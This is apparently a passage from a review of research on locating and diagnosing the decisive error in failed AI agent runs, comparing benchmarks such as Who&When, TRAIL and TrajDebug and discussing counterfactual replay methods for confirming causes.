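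Agreement on location, measured by F1, ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across the six tasks. Two ranges counted as a match if the steps they shared made up at least half of the steps they covered together. Agreement on the kind of failure, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. These figures cover only failures that both models called core, so they leave out disagreements about whether a failure was core. A human expert later resolved conflicts over core failures, which should make the final labels more reliable than the models' initial ones.

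Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest kappas, for a text game and a navigation task, to more complex sets of failure types. But the number of types can't be the whole explanation, because the science task has 15 types and a kappa of 0.53, higher than the 0.30 for the text game, which has only six.

### How well models locate the decisive error

When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on Who&When in 2025, their best method found the decisive step 14.2% of the time on average. Choosing steps at random would have been right about 12% of the time. The model identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases. In the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the decisive step.

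Qi and colleagues tested newer models on the same failures and on their own benchmark. The table gives the share of runs in which a model named the exact step without seeing the correct answer. The columns for GPT-4o and the newer models show the best result on each set, so the method or model may differ from row to row.

| Failed runs | Average steps | GPT-4o (2025) | Best of seven newer models | TrajDebug |
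|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | 8.7 | 16.6% | 46.8% | 48.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 51.6 | 8.8% | 27.6% | 22.4% |
| τ²-Bench | 29.3 | Not tested | 52.5% | 52.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 119.7 | Not tested | 17.4% | 24.4% |

On Who&When, the best result has roughly tripled since 2025, although the prompts also differed. Long coding runs are still difficult.

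TrajDebug, built by Qi and colleagues, uses a Qwen3 model in three stages. It first looks for errors that it can support with two quotations, one containing the mistake and one containing the instruction or fact that the mistake contradicts. It then checks whether the agent repaired each error and whether the error affected the end of the run or used up more than half of the steps. Finally, it chooses the decisive error from those that remain. In the airline example, it found 15 signs of error, grouped them into nine errors, kept four as candidates and chose step 25.

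This procedure raised Qwen3's average accuracy across seven sets of runs from 25.7% to 34.1%. Its advantage over the best newer model is less consistent. On τ²-Bench, it located the error in one more of the 400 runs than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. On SWE-Bench Pro, it located the error in 21 of 86 runs, compared with 15 for the best models.

Knowing exactly what failed may help more. GPT-5.4 used the task specification and the details of the failed tests to suggest labels to the human raters, and its suggestions matched the final label in 55.8% of the coding runs. When it was given only the run and told that the run had failed, it matched 10.5%. Some of the difference may come from raters adopting its suggestions, but developers usually have the test results and should give them to the rater.

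### Locating every error

Two other benchmarks from 2025 classify errors without singling out one decisive step. MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 types based on 200 runs by groups of agents. It focuses on reasoning and coordination. TRAIL also covers single agents, faults in tools and other systems, and successful runs. Its annotators marked 841 errors in 148 runs and rated the impact of each as low, medium or high. The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11% when it had to get both the location and the type right.

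Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. When GPT-5.4 read a whole run at once, it gave the right location and type for 14.6% of the errors it reported in research tasks and 1.4% in coding tasks. When it judged each tool call and model response separately inside the researchers' own system, the figures rose to 61.6% and 63.8%.

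Madvil and colleagues conclude that the evaluation method, not the model, is the bottleneck. The improvement is large, but they work for Deepchecks, the company behind the system. The score also counts only the errors a system reports, so missed errors don't lower it. Even a complete list of errors would not show which one made the run fail.

### Running the agent again

Annotators for Who&When and for Qi and colleagues' benchmark judged which errors were decisive by reading the runs. They considered what a correction would have changed, but they didn't have to make the correction and continue the run.

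Qi and colleagues did rerun agents, but from the beginning of the task, with feedback based on TrajDebug's diagnosis. Average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. These percentages correspond to 57 failed tasks, 28 of which succeeded on the second attempt. With feedback from a simple diagnostic prompt, 24 succeeded, and with the general reflection method, 20 did. They didn't report a second attempt without feedback, so some of the 28 might have succeeded anyway. The result also doesn't establish that the marked step caused the original failure.

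Huang and colleagues tested whether agents that had studied an earlier failure would avoid a similar one. When the failures were in carrying out single steps, agents avoided the new one 48.5% of the time if the model had correctly detected, located and diagnosed the old one, compared with 37.3% otherwise. Locating the old failure correctly didn't help by itself. The published figures imply that agents avoided the new failure only about 21% of the time when the location was right but the diagnosis was wrong. Differences between tasks may explain part of this, but an agent that blamed the payment method would gain little from knowing that step 25 went wrong.

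Other researchers have replayed runs with a suspected step changed. In *DoVer* (2025), a system picks the step it suspects, edits it, replays the run and compares the outcome with the original. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) uses a similar procedure, with the benchmark's evaluator scoring the new run. These replays test steps that the diagnostic systems chose, so they don't confirm the steps that people marked in the other benchmarks.

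Another approach is to create failures with a known cause. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark, has 12,326 labels from runs replayed with one inserted error, according to *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026). These errors, like mistakes inserted into shorter traces, may differ from the ones agents make themselves.

The same paper proposes a stricter test for natural failures, in which researchers restore the exact state of the run and have the same agent continue from two histories that differ only in the suspected cause. In the airline example, they would restore the reservation and payment balances as they were at step 25. The agent would offer the partial upgrade in one set of continuations and explain the cabin rule in the other. If the second set succeeded much more often, this would be good evidence that the offer caused the failure. Restoring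 the state is harder when an agent has used live websites or changed something that can't be undone.

A successful correction may not identify the earliest cause. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores diagnoses by replaying runs and credits any intervention that works, and it acknowledges this limit. The airline agent might still complete the task if told about the cabin rule at step 33, after the first payments had failed, even though the decisive error was eight steps earlier.
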